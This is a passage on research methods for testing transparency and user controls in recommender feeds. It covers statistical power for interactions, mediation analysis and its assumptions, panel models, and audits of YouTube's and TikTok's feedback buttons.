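Measuring an interaction takes many participants. Suppose ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. An experiment comparing the old app with the full update needs only about 20 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 1.3 points. The 2 × 2 experiment needs about 500 to have the same chance of detecting the interaction of 0.5 points.

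Part of the reason is that 0.5 is smaller than 1.3. The other part is that an interaction combines the noise in four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, while the average effect of the explanation compares one half of the participants with the other. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is therefore twice as large for the interaction. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people, and an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

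Adding a third factor doubles the standard error again. *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three factors in an experiment with 240 people on a fictitious short-video platform. The first two were whether the platform explained its recommendations and whether it offered user control. The third was whether participants had high or low algorithmic literacy, roughly how much they know about what algorithms do.

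Both features raised perceived transparency, perceived legitimacy and satisfaction with the platform. Literacy made a significant difference to these outcomes only when the platform had at least one of the features. Moon and colleagues conclude that people benefit unequally from transparency, which they describe as a new dimension of the digital divide.

None of the experiment's three outcomes is agency, so its results can't fill in the four cells of the agency table. They do show that user control made the platform seem more transparent. This may be because people learned something about the algorithm from the settings, as they would from a freshness slider, or because a halo effect raised every rating.

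The finding about literacy comes from a three-way interaction, meaning that the way explanation and control combine differs between people with high and low literacy. With equal groups, there would be 30 people in each of the eight. Measured in standard deviations, the precision would be:

| What the researchers want to know | Groups compared | Standard error | Smallest significant estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
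| Average effect of explanation | 2 groups of 120 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Does its effect depend on user control? | 4 groups of 60 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Does that dependence differ with literacy? | 8 groups of 30 | 0.52 | 1.01 |

The last standard error is √(8/30) because the calculation adds and subtracts eight averages, each with a variance of 1/30. The three-way interaction could therefore be significant only if the estimate was at least a full standard deviation. If literacy makes no difference when both features are absent and the same difference in each of the other three conditions, that difference must also be about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for a few minutes' use of an invented platform.

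Such an effect is possible. But if the true three-way interaction were half a standard deviation, a study of this size would detect it only about 16% of the time, and any significant estimate would be at least twice the true value. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,000 people. The interaction was significant for all three outcomes, but these are not independent confirmations because the same people gave all the ratings, so an unusual group could have affected all three.

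Moon and colleagues also couldn't assign literacy at random, so age or education might explain the difference, as with AI competence in Wang's news experiment. To test the effect of literacy itself, researchers could give a random half of the participants a lesson on how feeds work and the rest a lesson on something else.

### Studies with a missing group

Some studies of transparency and control leave out the group that has control but no explanation. In *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planned to recruit 500 people through Prolific and randomly assign each to one of five versions of a news site. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the paper.

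| Version | Notice about data use | Can refuse data collection | Can choose the share of AI-recommended news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 shows how the notice affects people who can't act on it. Versions 2 to 5 form a 2 × 2 design that can test whether the two kinds of control strengthen each other. With 100 people per version, an interaction would have to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

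But every version with a control also has the notice, so the experiment can't be used to tell whether the notice does more for people who have control, which is the 0.5 in the invented example. A site can't easily ask people to accept data collection without mentioning it, but it could let them choose how much AI-recommended news they want without showing the notice. Adding this as a sixth version would complete the design. The notice is also a narrow form of transparency, because it covers which data the site uses but not how the site ranks articles.

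*Interactive transparency*, which Molina and Sundar explored for content moderation in 2022, also combines explanation with control. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* uses the term for systems that "afford users the option to provide feedback". For example, a moderation system might list the words that lead it to flag a post and let users suggest others. To isolate the effect of letting users suggest words, an experiment can compare this system with one that only shows the list. If the comparison system shows nothing, any difference could come from seeing the list, being able to suggest words, or both.

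The evidence that people dislike explanations they can't act on comes largely from interviews. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu and several of the same researchers built a clickable mock-up that looked like TikTok. It had sliders for how much each type of data should count, a label showing which data was used to recommend each post, and a setting for mixing in random content. It also had a "Data Diary", a read-only log of how users' actions had changed their recommendations.

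Nineteen people tried it in 75-minute video calls. Five found the diary particularly informative, but five complained that they could do nothing with it, and some said it made them feel watched. They wanted to delete entries or stop particular actions from influencing their feeds. One man said of the services he already used that "understanding algorithm logic did not translate into feeling in control". Another called information without control an "illusion of control", because it reassures people that the platform isn't hiding anything but leaves them powerless.

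If explanations frustrate people who can't act on them, the explanation in the invented app might lower agency when there are no settings, say from 3.8 to 3.5. The interaction would then be 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The interviews can't confirm this, because everyone saw the diary alongside sliders that appeared to work. A diary that people can't edit may be more annoying just after they have adjusted everything else, and people who had never seen the sliders might have found it interesting. Participants compared no information, information without control, and both, but nobody seems to have considered control without information.

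The ratings of the mock-up are even harder to interpret. The published test statistics imply that all 19 participants found it more transparent than the services they used, and that 18 thought it gave them more control while one saw no difference. But they were comparing their general memory of several services with a new design a researcher showed them. They were also mostly young and knew a lot about media and algorithms, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. The sliders changed no real feed, so participants rated the control they imagined they would have.

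### Controls that do nothing

The shared-agency experiment would also have measured how people respond to a control that has no effect. Wu and colleagues planned to show everyone the same 12 headlines, whether or not they allowed data collection, but people who refused would see a note calling the headlines random. To make the selection seem personal, the researchers would first ask participants about their politics. They chose the headlines using an earlier test, in which 55 people picked the more interesting headline from each of 25 pairs. The researchers kept popular headlines that Democrats and Republicans had picked about equally often.

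If people with more control also saw better news, they might feel more in charge because they liked the articles. Showing everyone the same news regardless of their control settings avoids this problem, but it also means that any rise in perceived control would be a placebo effect.

*The Illusion of Control*, the 2018 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, made such effects a concern for anyone who tests settings by asking people how they feel. In the later experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the fake slider shuffled the feed, so viewers could see that something had happened, whereas a disconnected slider changes nothing. Comparing the two would show how much people value any visible response. Comparing the shuffling slider with a working one would show whether people notice that the feed changed in the direction they wanted.

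Suppose viewers of the invented app rate their sense of control at 3.8 with no slider, 4.3 with a disconnected one and 4.5 with a working one. Then 0.5 of the 0.7-point increase occurs even when the slider does nothing. Because a working slider adds only 0.2 points over a disconnected one, a rise in perceived agency on this questionnaire would be poor evidence of effective control. The working slider could still be useful, since only it changes the feed.

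Viewers would have good reason to believe that the slider works, because the app told them so and a short session gives them little chance to find out otherwise. People may also value having an option they don't use. In *Out of control?*, an experiment with 248 people on a news recommender, offering explicit settings raised perceived control but not satisfaction, and people seldom used the settings. If, say, 10% of people used them and only those people felt more in control, their ratings would have to rise by an average of 3 points to raise the overall average by 0.3. It's more likely that the settings also reassured people who never used them.

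Two participants in the mock-up study said that just knowing the features existed made them trust the platform more, even if they didn't use them or weren't sure what they did. That reassurance is justified if a setting works, because the option will be there when they want it, but a fake setting would be just as reassuring until someone needed it.

The feeling of control may not last. Several participants said that seeing unwanted content again after dismissing it had made them feel less in control of existing services. Another warned that promising control without delivering it would make people more frustrated. A placebo effect that is strong after one minute could therefore reverse after a month, and a short experiment wouldn't detect the change.

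A fake control can do harm. A viewer who believes she has reduced the sports clips has less reason to complain or switch to another feed. Even real controls can distract people. One participant said that having so many options made her think less about whether the company was selling her data and more about how to adjust her feed. Storms and colleagues also warn about designs that only make users feel in control. If regulators judged platforms by how much control users feel they have, a slider that does nothing might be the cheapest way to comply.

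A good explanation should help people tell a fake control from a real one. Researchers could test this with a 2 × 2 design that crosses a disconnected or working slider with a count of news clips before and after the viewer moves it. If transparency helps people judge their control, their ratings might look like this:

| | Disconnected slider | Working slider | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
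| No count | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Before-and-after count | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The interaction of 1.4 shows that viewers who see the count feel in control mainly when they actually have control. On average, the count lowers perceived agency by 0.1, which taken alone would suggest that this kind of transparency does nothing or slightly backfires.

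## Testing the steps and their order

A before-and-after count can help a viewer judge her control only if she looks at it and understands it. Attention therefore belongs in the expected chain from explanation to agency:

explanation → attention → understanding → agency

Any step can fail to lead to the next. An experiment that measures only agency can't show where this happened or, if agency rises, whether understanding contributed.

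### Two frameworks for the steps

In *A Literature Review of Personalization Transparency and Control*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2021) put awareness between transparency and control. They reviewed 31 articles, mostly on personalised marketing, found that researchers often used "transparency" and "control" interchangeably, and proposed separate definitions. Transparency is how much a firm discloses about how it collects, processes or shares personal data, and awareness is how much people know about these practices. Actual control is how far people can start, stop or maintain the practices, and perceived control is how far they think they can.

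Their transparency–awareness–control framework connects the terms through seven propositions:

1. Transparency is a condition for awareness, and more of it brings more awareness.
2. Awareness is a condition for perceived control.
3. Awareness is a condition for actual control.
4. Awareness is a condition for wanting control.
5. Awareness leads to control only if people want control enough.
6. It also does so only if they have the knowledge and skills to exert control.
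7. More actual control tends to bring more perceived control.

Average effects shrink quickly when so many conditions must hold. Suppose a notice makes half of an app's viewers aware of how it uses their data, 40% of those want to change something, and half of these know how. Only 10% of viewers gain any control. If each of them feels one point more in control, the average rises by 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, an experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. Wang found that a news explanation mostly helped people with high AI competence, which fits the proposition about ability, though the finding concerns understanding rather than control.

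Some of the conditions look too strict. Segijn and colleagues argue that high control can't occur with low transparency, because people can't stop a practice they don't know about. But someone who sets her browser to block all third-party cookies also blocks the ones a site never disclosed. Perceived control requires even less transparency. Someone who doesn't know that an algorithm ranks her feed may feel entirely in charge of it, and learning about the algorithm could lower her perceived control.

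The review contains little evidence about the link between transparency and control. Only two of the 31 studies covered both, and neither was published. One was a master's thesis based on interviews, and the other was a doctoral dissertation. Segijn and colleagues present the propositions as claims for future research to test. They wrote the propositions for personal data in marketing, although they expect the framework to apply to areas such as news recommendations.

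Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the User Experience of Recommender Systems*, offer a framework for such tests. In this framework, objective aspects of a system, such as whether a notice appears, affect how people perceive the system, for instance how clear it seems. Those perceptions then affect their experience and behaviour. Personal characteristics and the situation also have an effect. Researchers can randomise the objective aspect, measure the other steps, and estimate the paths with a structural equation model.

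Knijnenburg and colleagues applied the framework in four field trials and two controlled experiments. In all of them, the perceived quality or variety of the recommendations was an important mediator. Measuring both behaviour and ratings helped them interpret the results. Less browsing, for example, could be a sign that people found the system more effective, but someone who saw only the logs might think they were losing interest.

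When people are randomly assigned to see a notice, any effect between the notice and their ratings must run from the notice to the ratings. The order among the ratings is less certain, because models with different causal directions can fit the same data equally well.

### Measuring attention with eye tracking

*When recommendations are explainable* (2026), the eye-tracking experiment in Wang's dissertation, recorded where people looked. Most researchers who study attention to explanations instead ask people what they noticed or remember. In a laboratory, 277 people used a film recommender with one of seven designs. Six designs each paired one of three kinds of explanation with one of two formats, and the seventh had no explanation.

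A local explanation gives a reason for one recommendation, for instance that a film stars an actor from another film the person watched. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance that it recommends popular genres. The joint version combined the two. In one example, people read that AI had compared the film's features with their profile and that the film was a 75% fit. Each kind came as text alone or with illustrations.

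The study measured attention as fixation duration, the time a person's eyes rested on parts of the screen that the researchers had marked out in advance. It also measured perceived and objective understanding, trust in the recommender and general attitude towards it.

Joint explanations produced the best understanding on both measures. People also looked at them for longer than at local or global ones, and those who looked longer understood more. In the structural equation model, attention accounted for part of the effect of joint explanations on understanding. Wang reports no clear difference between local and global explanations, but with about 80 people in each of these two groups, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.3 standard deviations.

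The results for trust and attitude were different. Joint explanations modestly improved both when presented as text alone, but not with illustrations. Attention didn't explain the improvement, because people who looked longer were no more trusting or favourable. It also doesn't seem to explain why the illustrations removed the benefit, since people spent about as long on both formats. Wang suggests that poorly matched pictures add mental effort, and that trust depends more on quick impressions than on careful reading.

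Researchers can randomly assign people to an explanation, but not to how long they look at it. Someone who is curious about technology may read for longer and also do better on the test, which would make attention seem more useful than it is. A skilled reader might finish quickly and understand everything, which would make attention seem less useful than it is. Wang notes that very long viewing can be a sign of difficulty. Joint explanations also contain more information, so people might take longer to read them even if the extra information, rather than the extra time, improved their understanding.

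To test attention itself, researchers could show everyone the same joint explanation, but randomly assign each person to see it for five or twenty seconds. If people who saw it for twenty seconds understood more, that would show that looking time affects understanding.

An exploratory analysis in the dissertation suggests another sequence, in which explanations improve objective understanding, which improves perceived understanding, which increases trust. This sequence and the finding that attention didn't mediate the effect on trust could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If an explanation raises attention by 0.4 standard deviations, and the links from attention to objective understanding, from objective to perceived understanding, and from perceived understanding to trust each have a strength of 0.3, then the effect on trust is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.01. A study of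 277 people could not detect an effect that small.

The experiment didn't measure agency, so it tests only the first part of the chain. The best explanation may also depend on what people need to do with it. *Exploring the role of local and global explanations in recommender systems* includes a controlled study in which 30 people used a recommender for research papers. Combining local and global explanations seemed most helpful for explaining how to improve the recommendations, which people need to know to steer them. But global explanations alone seemed more efficient for spotting papers wrongly recommended or left out, a task closer to oversight. These results are only suggestive because the study was small.

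### Why randomising the notice is not enough

Mediation analysis divides the total effect of a notice into an indirect effect, which passes through a mediator such as understanding, and a direct effect, which covers every other route. The usual version uses two equations:

understanding = a × notice + other influences

agency = c′ × notice + b × understanding + other influences

The indirect effect is a × b, the direct effect is c′, and the total effect is their sum. Random assignment protects the estimates of a and the total effect from confounding, but not the estimate of b, which comes from comparing viewers who understand the ranking with viewers who don't.

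Suppose the invented video app shows a notice to a random half of 400 viewers. The notice raises understanding by 0.4 standard deviations, but neither the notice nor understanding has any effect on agency. Skill with apps, which nobody measured, affects both understanding and agency with a strength of 0.55. The analysis would then give these results on average:

| | True effect | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
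| Notice on understanding (a) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Understanding on agency (b) | 0 | 0.30 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Direct effect (c′) | 0 | −0.12 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |

The estimate of b is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, because skilled viewers both understand more and feel more in control. Multiplying it by 0.40 gives an indirect effect of 0.12.

The negative direct effect comes from comparing viewers who have equal understanding. Viewers with the notice got some of their understanding from it, while those without it worked everything out themselves. At any given level of understanding, the viewers with the notice are therefore less skilled, by 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 standard deviations on average. Less skilled viewers feel less in control, so their agency is lower by 0.22 × 0.55, or 0.12. This apparent reduction exactly offsets the increase in agency that appears to come from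 understanding.

With 400 viewers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.19 for the indirect effect and from about −0.31 to 0.07 for the direct effect. A researcher could report that only the indirect effect is significant and conclude that the notice works entirely through understanding, when in fact the notice doesn't affect agency.

A total effect of zero casts doubt on an indirect effect but doesn't disprove it. A real notice might make viewers feel more in control by teaching them how the ranking works and less in control by revealing how few settings they have, and the two effects could cancel out.

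Asking about understanding before agency wouldn't stop skill from affecting both answers, since viewers had their skills before they answered either question. Adjusting for skill would help, but if 30% of the variation in skill scores were noise, a false indirect effect of about 0.05 would remain.

### The assumption behind mediation analysis

The indirect effect has a precise meaning for each viewer who gets the notice. It is the difference between her agency now and the agency she would have if she kept the notice but had only the understanding she would have had without it:

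indirect effect = agency(notice, understanding with notice) − agency(notice, understanding without notice)

Researchers can observe the first quantity, but they can't observe the second unless the viewer learned nothing from the notice. A viewer who learned something from it no longer has the understanding she would have had without it, so researchers have to estimate the second quantity from other viewers.

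*A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) sets out an assumption, called sequential ignorability, that makes this estimate valid. First, who gets the notice must be effectively random, perhaps after researchers adjust for characteristics the viewers had beforehand. Second, among viewers with the same characteristics and the same notice condition, their understanding must also be effectively random, unrelated to how much agency each viewer would report. Randomising the notice guarantees the first part but not the second, which skill violates in the invented experiment.

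Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help, because the notice may affect the confounder. Suppose the notice prompts viewers to explore the settings menu, and doing so both teaches them about the ranking and makes them feel in charge. Exploration then confounds the link between understanding and agency if researchers ignore it, but adjusting for it in the usual way removes part of the notice's effect.

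In *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) criticised psychologists for treating mediation analysis as a routine addition to an experiment. They argued that the usual estimates are likely to be biased when researchers haven't manipulated the mediator, and that establishing a mechanism normally takes a series of experiments.

When such experiments aren't available, researchers can at least calculate how strong the confounding would have to be. Imai and colleagues use the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the mediator and those on the outcome, which they call ρ (rho). Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The researcher tries other values and recalculates the indirect effect each time. For the invented experiment, this gives:

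| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 |

The effect disappears at about 0.3, the correlation that skill produces here (0.55 × 0.55). Researchers who didn't know about skill would have to judge whether a correlation of 0.3 is plausible. It certainly is for two questionnaire ratings of the same app, because a general liking for the app could produce that much by itself. A link between a prediction test and a record of how well viewers' settings worked would be harder to explain away, though skill could still affect both.

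A high threshold for ρ doesn't rule out confounding, because the method assumes that the notice did not affect the confounders. The method would therefore not account for viewers exploring the settings menu because of the notice.

### Varying understanding as well

A more convincing test would also randomise understanding. Researchers could give a random half of the app's viewers a ten-minute lesson on the ranking, with practice at predicting which clip comes first. The others would get an equally long lesson on video editing, with a quiz of similar difficulty so that both groups feel equally competent afterwards.

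If the ranking lesson raised understanding by 0.8 standard deviations and agency by 0.16, each standard deviation of understanding would raise agency by 0.2. A notice that raised understanding by 0.4 should then raise agency by about 0.08 through understanding. In the example where only skill connects understanding and agency, the lesson would leave agency unchanged, which would show that the indirect effect was false.

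That calculation assumes the lesson affects agency only through understanding. A lesson that also mentioned where to find the settings could increase agency in another way. Some viewers will also learn little from the lesson, so researchers face the same problems interpreting the results as in an encouragement design, where they randomly assign prompts but don't control who acts on them.

Crossing the lesson with the notice would test the mechanism more directly. These are invented average ratings of agency, from 1 to 7:

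| | No notice | Notice | Effect of notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lesson on editing | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Lesson on the ranking | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |

The notice makes no difference to viewers who have already learned everything in it, which is what one would expect if it works by improving understanding. If it still raised agency by 0.3 after the ranking lesson, it would be more likely to work in some other way, such as by making viewers feel that the company respects them. The test would need a large sample because it depends on an interaction.

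Bullock and colleagues also warned that people differ in ways that can mislead even a researcher who randomises both steps. Suppose half the viewers are beginners and half are experts:

| | Notice raises understanding by | Each unit of understanding raises agency by | True indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginners | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Experts | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

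The beginners learn from the notice but never open the settings, so their knowledge doesn't make them feel more in control. The experts would benefit from knowing more, but they already know what is in the notice. One experiment would correctly find that the notice raises understanding by 0.4 on average, and another that understanding raises agency by 0.4. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16, although the true effect is zero for everyone. Researchers can check for this problem by estimating each step separately for beginners and experts, but they have to know which differences between people matter.

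### Surveying the same people again

Sometimes researchers can't randomise understanding, for example when they study what people learn from years of using an app. Surveying the same people several times, in a panel survey, can then provide better evidence than surveying them once. If a viewer's awareness of the ranking rises in January and her sense of control rises in June, the change in control can't have caused the earlier change in awareness.

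Researchers often analyse such data with a cross-lagged model, which uses each viewer's January ratings of control and awareness to predict each of those ratings in June. Including January control when predicting June control partly accounts for her starting level. If January awareness predicts June control but January control doesn't predict June awareness, the researcher may conclude that awareness comes first.

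Stable differences between people can mislead this model. Suppose confidence with technology never changes and accounts for half the variation in both ratings in both months. The other half comes from passing moods that don't last until the next survey, and awareness and control don't affect each other. Every pair of ratings then correlates at 0.5, whether they concern the same topic or the same month. The path from January awareness to June control is:

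(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

The path from January control to June awareness is also 0.33. Both paths appear because each January rating is a noisy measure of confidence, though together they make awareness and control seem to reinforce each other. Someone's January awareness adds information about how confident she is, and therefore about how she will rate her control in June.

A random-intercept cross-lagged model separates these stable differences from change. It treats each person's usual levels of awareness and control as latent variables, then analyses how far she departs from them at each survey. It can then test whether a viewer who is more aware than usual in January feels more in control than usual in June. In this example she doesn't, so the model would find no cross-lagged effect. The model generally needs at least three surveys, because two don't give enough information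 to separate a person's usual level from temporary changes.

This removes confounders that stay the same and have a constant effect, such as lasting confidence, even if nobody measured them. It can't remove confounders that change. For example, the app might publish a clearer description of its ranking in January and add new settings in March. Viewers' awareness would rise before their sense of control, but the settings would have caused the later increase in control. A viewer who begins using the app more could also learn about the ranking first and discover the settings later.

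If learning about the ranking affects people's sense of control for only two weeks, surveys five months apart will probably miss the effect. Asking people about algorithms repeatedly may also make them more aware of algorithms. Viewers who feel powerless may drop out, which can distort the results as it does in a single survey of current users.

Panel studies that follow both algorithm awareness and agency are hard to find. PsyPost's *Study explores link between social media algorithms and loneliness* describes two related studies, a one-time survey of 468 Instagram users and a study that followed young adults over time. The researchers expected people who saw the algorithm as responsive and supportive to feel less lonely. But an algorithm can seem responsive to someone who has no say over it, so that perception isn't a measure of agency.

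The Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' study reported feeling more in control months after learning about the news feed algorithm. But all of them had learned about it, so the study had no comparison group to show how their feelings would have changed otherwise.

Wang calls for longitudinal research on how explanations affect people, including whether people tire of them. Such a study could randomly assign a notice at the start, test understanding after a week, and measure agency after one month and six months. It would show whether the notice has a lasting effect on agency and whether understanding changes first. Researchers could also randomise the ranking lesson to test whether the gain in understanding causes the later change in agency.

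## Tests on live platforms

A notice that works for months in a study may still fail on a real platform, because participants often use an app built by the researchers. Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen (2024), in *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation*, call this a weakness of research on news recommenders. They cite explanations and interactive designs that influenced what readers chose or intended to read. But researchers rarely evaluate such designs in live systems, which limits what we can know about their true effects on behaviour and opinions.

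*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a test on Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. Users said in a survey that they preferred to have explanations, but when researchers then added explanations to the live site for some users, those users opened articles no more often than the others. The researchers suspected that the explanations weren't prominent enough. Opening articles is also a poor measure of agency, since an explanation can help users decide what to skip.

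One reason for such differences is that people scroll through feeds out of habit and seldom look at the menus. In the news experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, participants earned $15 for completing the study, and those with the redesigned recommender had to go past a page about their inferred interests to read more articles. The researchers also hid instructions in ten articles, which gave participants a reason to read closely that ordinary readers don't have.

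A mock feed also has lower stakes. Someone may try every setting on a feed that will disappear in half an hour, but hesitate to reset an account that took her years to build up. In a short study, she sees a notice only while it is new, whereas on a real platform she might see it hundreds of times and stop noticing it.

Real feeds also adapt to what people watch. Suppose a slider in the invented video app cuts sports clips from 20% of a viewer's feed to 14%. She still watches most of the sports clips she gets to the end, and the app counts this as interest. A month later, sports clips are back at 19%. A ten-minute study would record only the fall to 14%.

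### Experiments run by platforms

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its service. This can show how a notice or setting affects real behaviour over weeks or months, often without users knowing they are in an experiment. But companies usually record clicks and viewing time, so to measure perceived agency they would have to add a questionnaire, and the people who answer it may differ between versions.

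A shared recommender can also distort the comparison. If half the app's viewers use a new setting to remove sports clips, a system that learns from everyone may start recommending fewer sports clips to the other half. The difference between the groups would then understate the setting's effect.

Outside researchers who work with a company have to accept its constraints. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) reports two studies run on a live news site in August and December, when traffic was low. The site couldn't reserve users for the recommender tests, so other tests ran at the same time. The researchers also couldn't release the user data for others to check.

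Researchers can instead run their own service. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe building POPROX, a live platform for studying news recommendation with long-term users. They found surprising gaps in the existing literature when they tried to apply it to features common in commercial news products. A platform like this lets researchers randomise explanations and follow the same readers for months, though its readers may be unusually interested in news or in research.

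### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

A browser extension can add buttons or notices to a website and record what the site shows next, so researchers can run an experiment on a live platform without the company's help. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, did this on YouTube with 22,722 volunteers and published the results in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). The volunteers shared about 568 million video recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022).

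The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. For four randomly assigned groups, pressing it sent YouTube one of four existing signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested". For a fifth group, the button was a placebo that sent nothing. Mozilla explained while the study was under way that a sixth group didn't see the button but could still use YouTube's own controls.

The placebo group makes the test informative. People in it also rejected videos, so their later recommendations show roughly what happens when YouTube receives no signal.

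Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes how the team judged the results. It paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants rated about 40,000 pairs for similarity, and a machine learning model estimated the rest. A pair that was too similar counted as a bad recommendation. In the placebo group, the model put the rate at about 2.3%, or 23 in every 1,000 pairs. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, from which the last column follows:

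| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad recommendations left per 1,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (placebo) | | 23 |
| Not interested | 11% | 20 |
| Dislike | 12% | 20 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 16 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 13 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the groups were compared using pairs that the assistants had rated, which were not representative of all recommendations. It still helps explain why, as Mozilla also found, people felt the controls didn't change their recommendations at all. Even the best button removed only about ten similar videos per 1,000, which few people would notice. Perceived agency was therefore low partly because effective control was small, though some users may have underestimated a button that had some effect.

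How well a button works also depends on what the person wanted. After people sent "Don't recommend channel", about 0.1% of their recommendations came from that same channel, roughly three quarters less than the 0.4% in the placebo group. Similar videos from any channel fell by only 43%. A YouTube spokesperson objected to the report in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, saying that the controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair objection to counting every similar video as a failure of the controls. But someone who presses "Not interested" on a gruesome clip probably wants fewer gruesome clips, whoever uploaded them.

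The sixth group let Mozilla test whether an easier button encourages people to give feedback. Those who saw the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who didn't. People varied so much that this difference wasn't statistically significant. It became significant, at 50 versus 23, when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. But the button could push people over that limit, so the exclusion may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. The exclusion probably made the button's effect look smaller, but Mozilla's statement that the button clearly more than doubled feedback is still too confident.

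The volunteers had chosen to help investigate YouTube, so they may have rejected more videos, or different ones, than most users would. The results also describe YouTube as it was in 2022.

### Test accounts on TikTok

Browser extensions miss much of what people do on their phones, and about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, therefore tested TikTok's mobile app with accounts they controlled, often called sock puppets. They first trained each account to appear interested in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 of the results and then watching every matching video among the next 200 in the feed. By the end of this phase, the chosen topic had made up 44.5% of the videos in the cooking and sports betting feeds and 38% in the fitness feeds. In the feeds of untrained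 accounts, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other two topics.

The researchers then cloned the trained accounts by copying their viewing history to new ones. In a check using cooking videos, four clones got about as many of these videos as the original account, and clearly more than new accounts without a copied history. Clones start with the same history, so if one presses a button and another doesn't, earlier viewing can't explain a difference in their feeds.

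In a first test, six clones of a cooking account each saw 200 more videos. Two kept watching the cooking videos, two skipped them within two seconds, and two watched them and then marked them "Not Interested":

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
| --- | --- |
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

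TikTok accounts that pressed the button saw 84% fewer cooking videos than accounts that kept watching. But a real viewer who is tired of cooking would probably skip the videos anyway, so accounts that skipped them are a fairer comparison. Cooking made up 16% of the videos those accounts saw and 4.75% for accounts that pressed the button, which is about 70% less. This comparison is also imperfect, because the accounts that pressed the button watched the video first, which TikTok can treat as a sign of interest. Pressing it straight away might work better.

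The statistical tests treated the videos as independent, although each result came from only two accounts and videos in the same feed depend on each other. The repeated runs are therefore more convincing than any single test. In ten of the 15 runs across the three topics, pressing the button reduced the unwanted topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, the two worked about equally well.

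The 11% that Mozilla found for YouTube's "Not interested" looks much worse, but it measured what happened after ordinary people rejected a video, whatever else they watched. The TikTok accounts rejected every video on a topic for 200 videos in a row. Few people would be that consistent, particularly as the button appears only in the share menu or after a long press.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happens when a user starts watching videos on a topic again after skipping them. Some accounts did this while matching accounts went on skipping. The researchers call it a relapse if the accounts that resumed watching then get significantly more of the topic. This happened in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Relapses were less common among accounts that had pressed "Not Interested".

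According to the abstract, a topic came to dominate many accounts' feeds again once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest in it. But these accounts also began watching every video on the topic to the end. A feed that responds to this is working well for someone whose tastes have changed, but it is seriously failing someone who is trying to give up gambling and watches a few betting clips in a weak moment. Test accounts have no goals of their own, so researchers must assume a goal before they can calculate effective control, and they can't use these accounts to measure perceived agency.

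Donated data can fill part of this gap, because people can share their viewing history and also tell researchers what they wanted to see. But comparing people who used a control with people who didn't brings back confounding.

Results for one button don't carry over to other controls. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) lists several that the TikTok study didn't test. Instagram lets users reset their feed, exclude keywords and choose how much political content they see. YouTube Shorts lets them call a clip "Irrelevant" or "Boring", and the Chinese apps Douyin and Bilibili have sliders for the share of favourite topics. If researchers can clone accounts on Instagram, X, Threads or YouTube, they could also test newer tools for tuning feeds there. They could request less of a topic on one clone and make no request on another with the same history.

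A test should also check whether a setting lasts. Fabbri describes a case before the District Court of Amsterdam in which the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram switched people back to a profiled feed after they had chosen a chronological one. Auditors who checked only the first screen after the choice would miss this.

### Encouraging people to use a control

Encouragement designs, which randomise a prompt and leave people free to ignore it, suit live platforms because researchers can't force anyone to use a setting. Suppose the invented app shows a random half of its viewers a message about its freshness slider and later asks everyone to rate their agency from 1 to 7:

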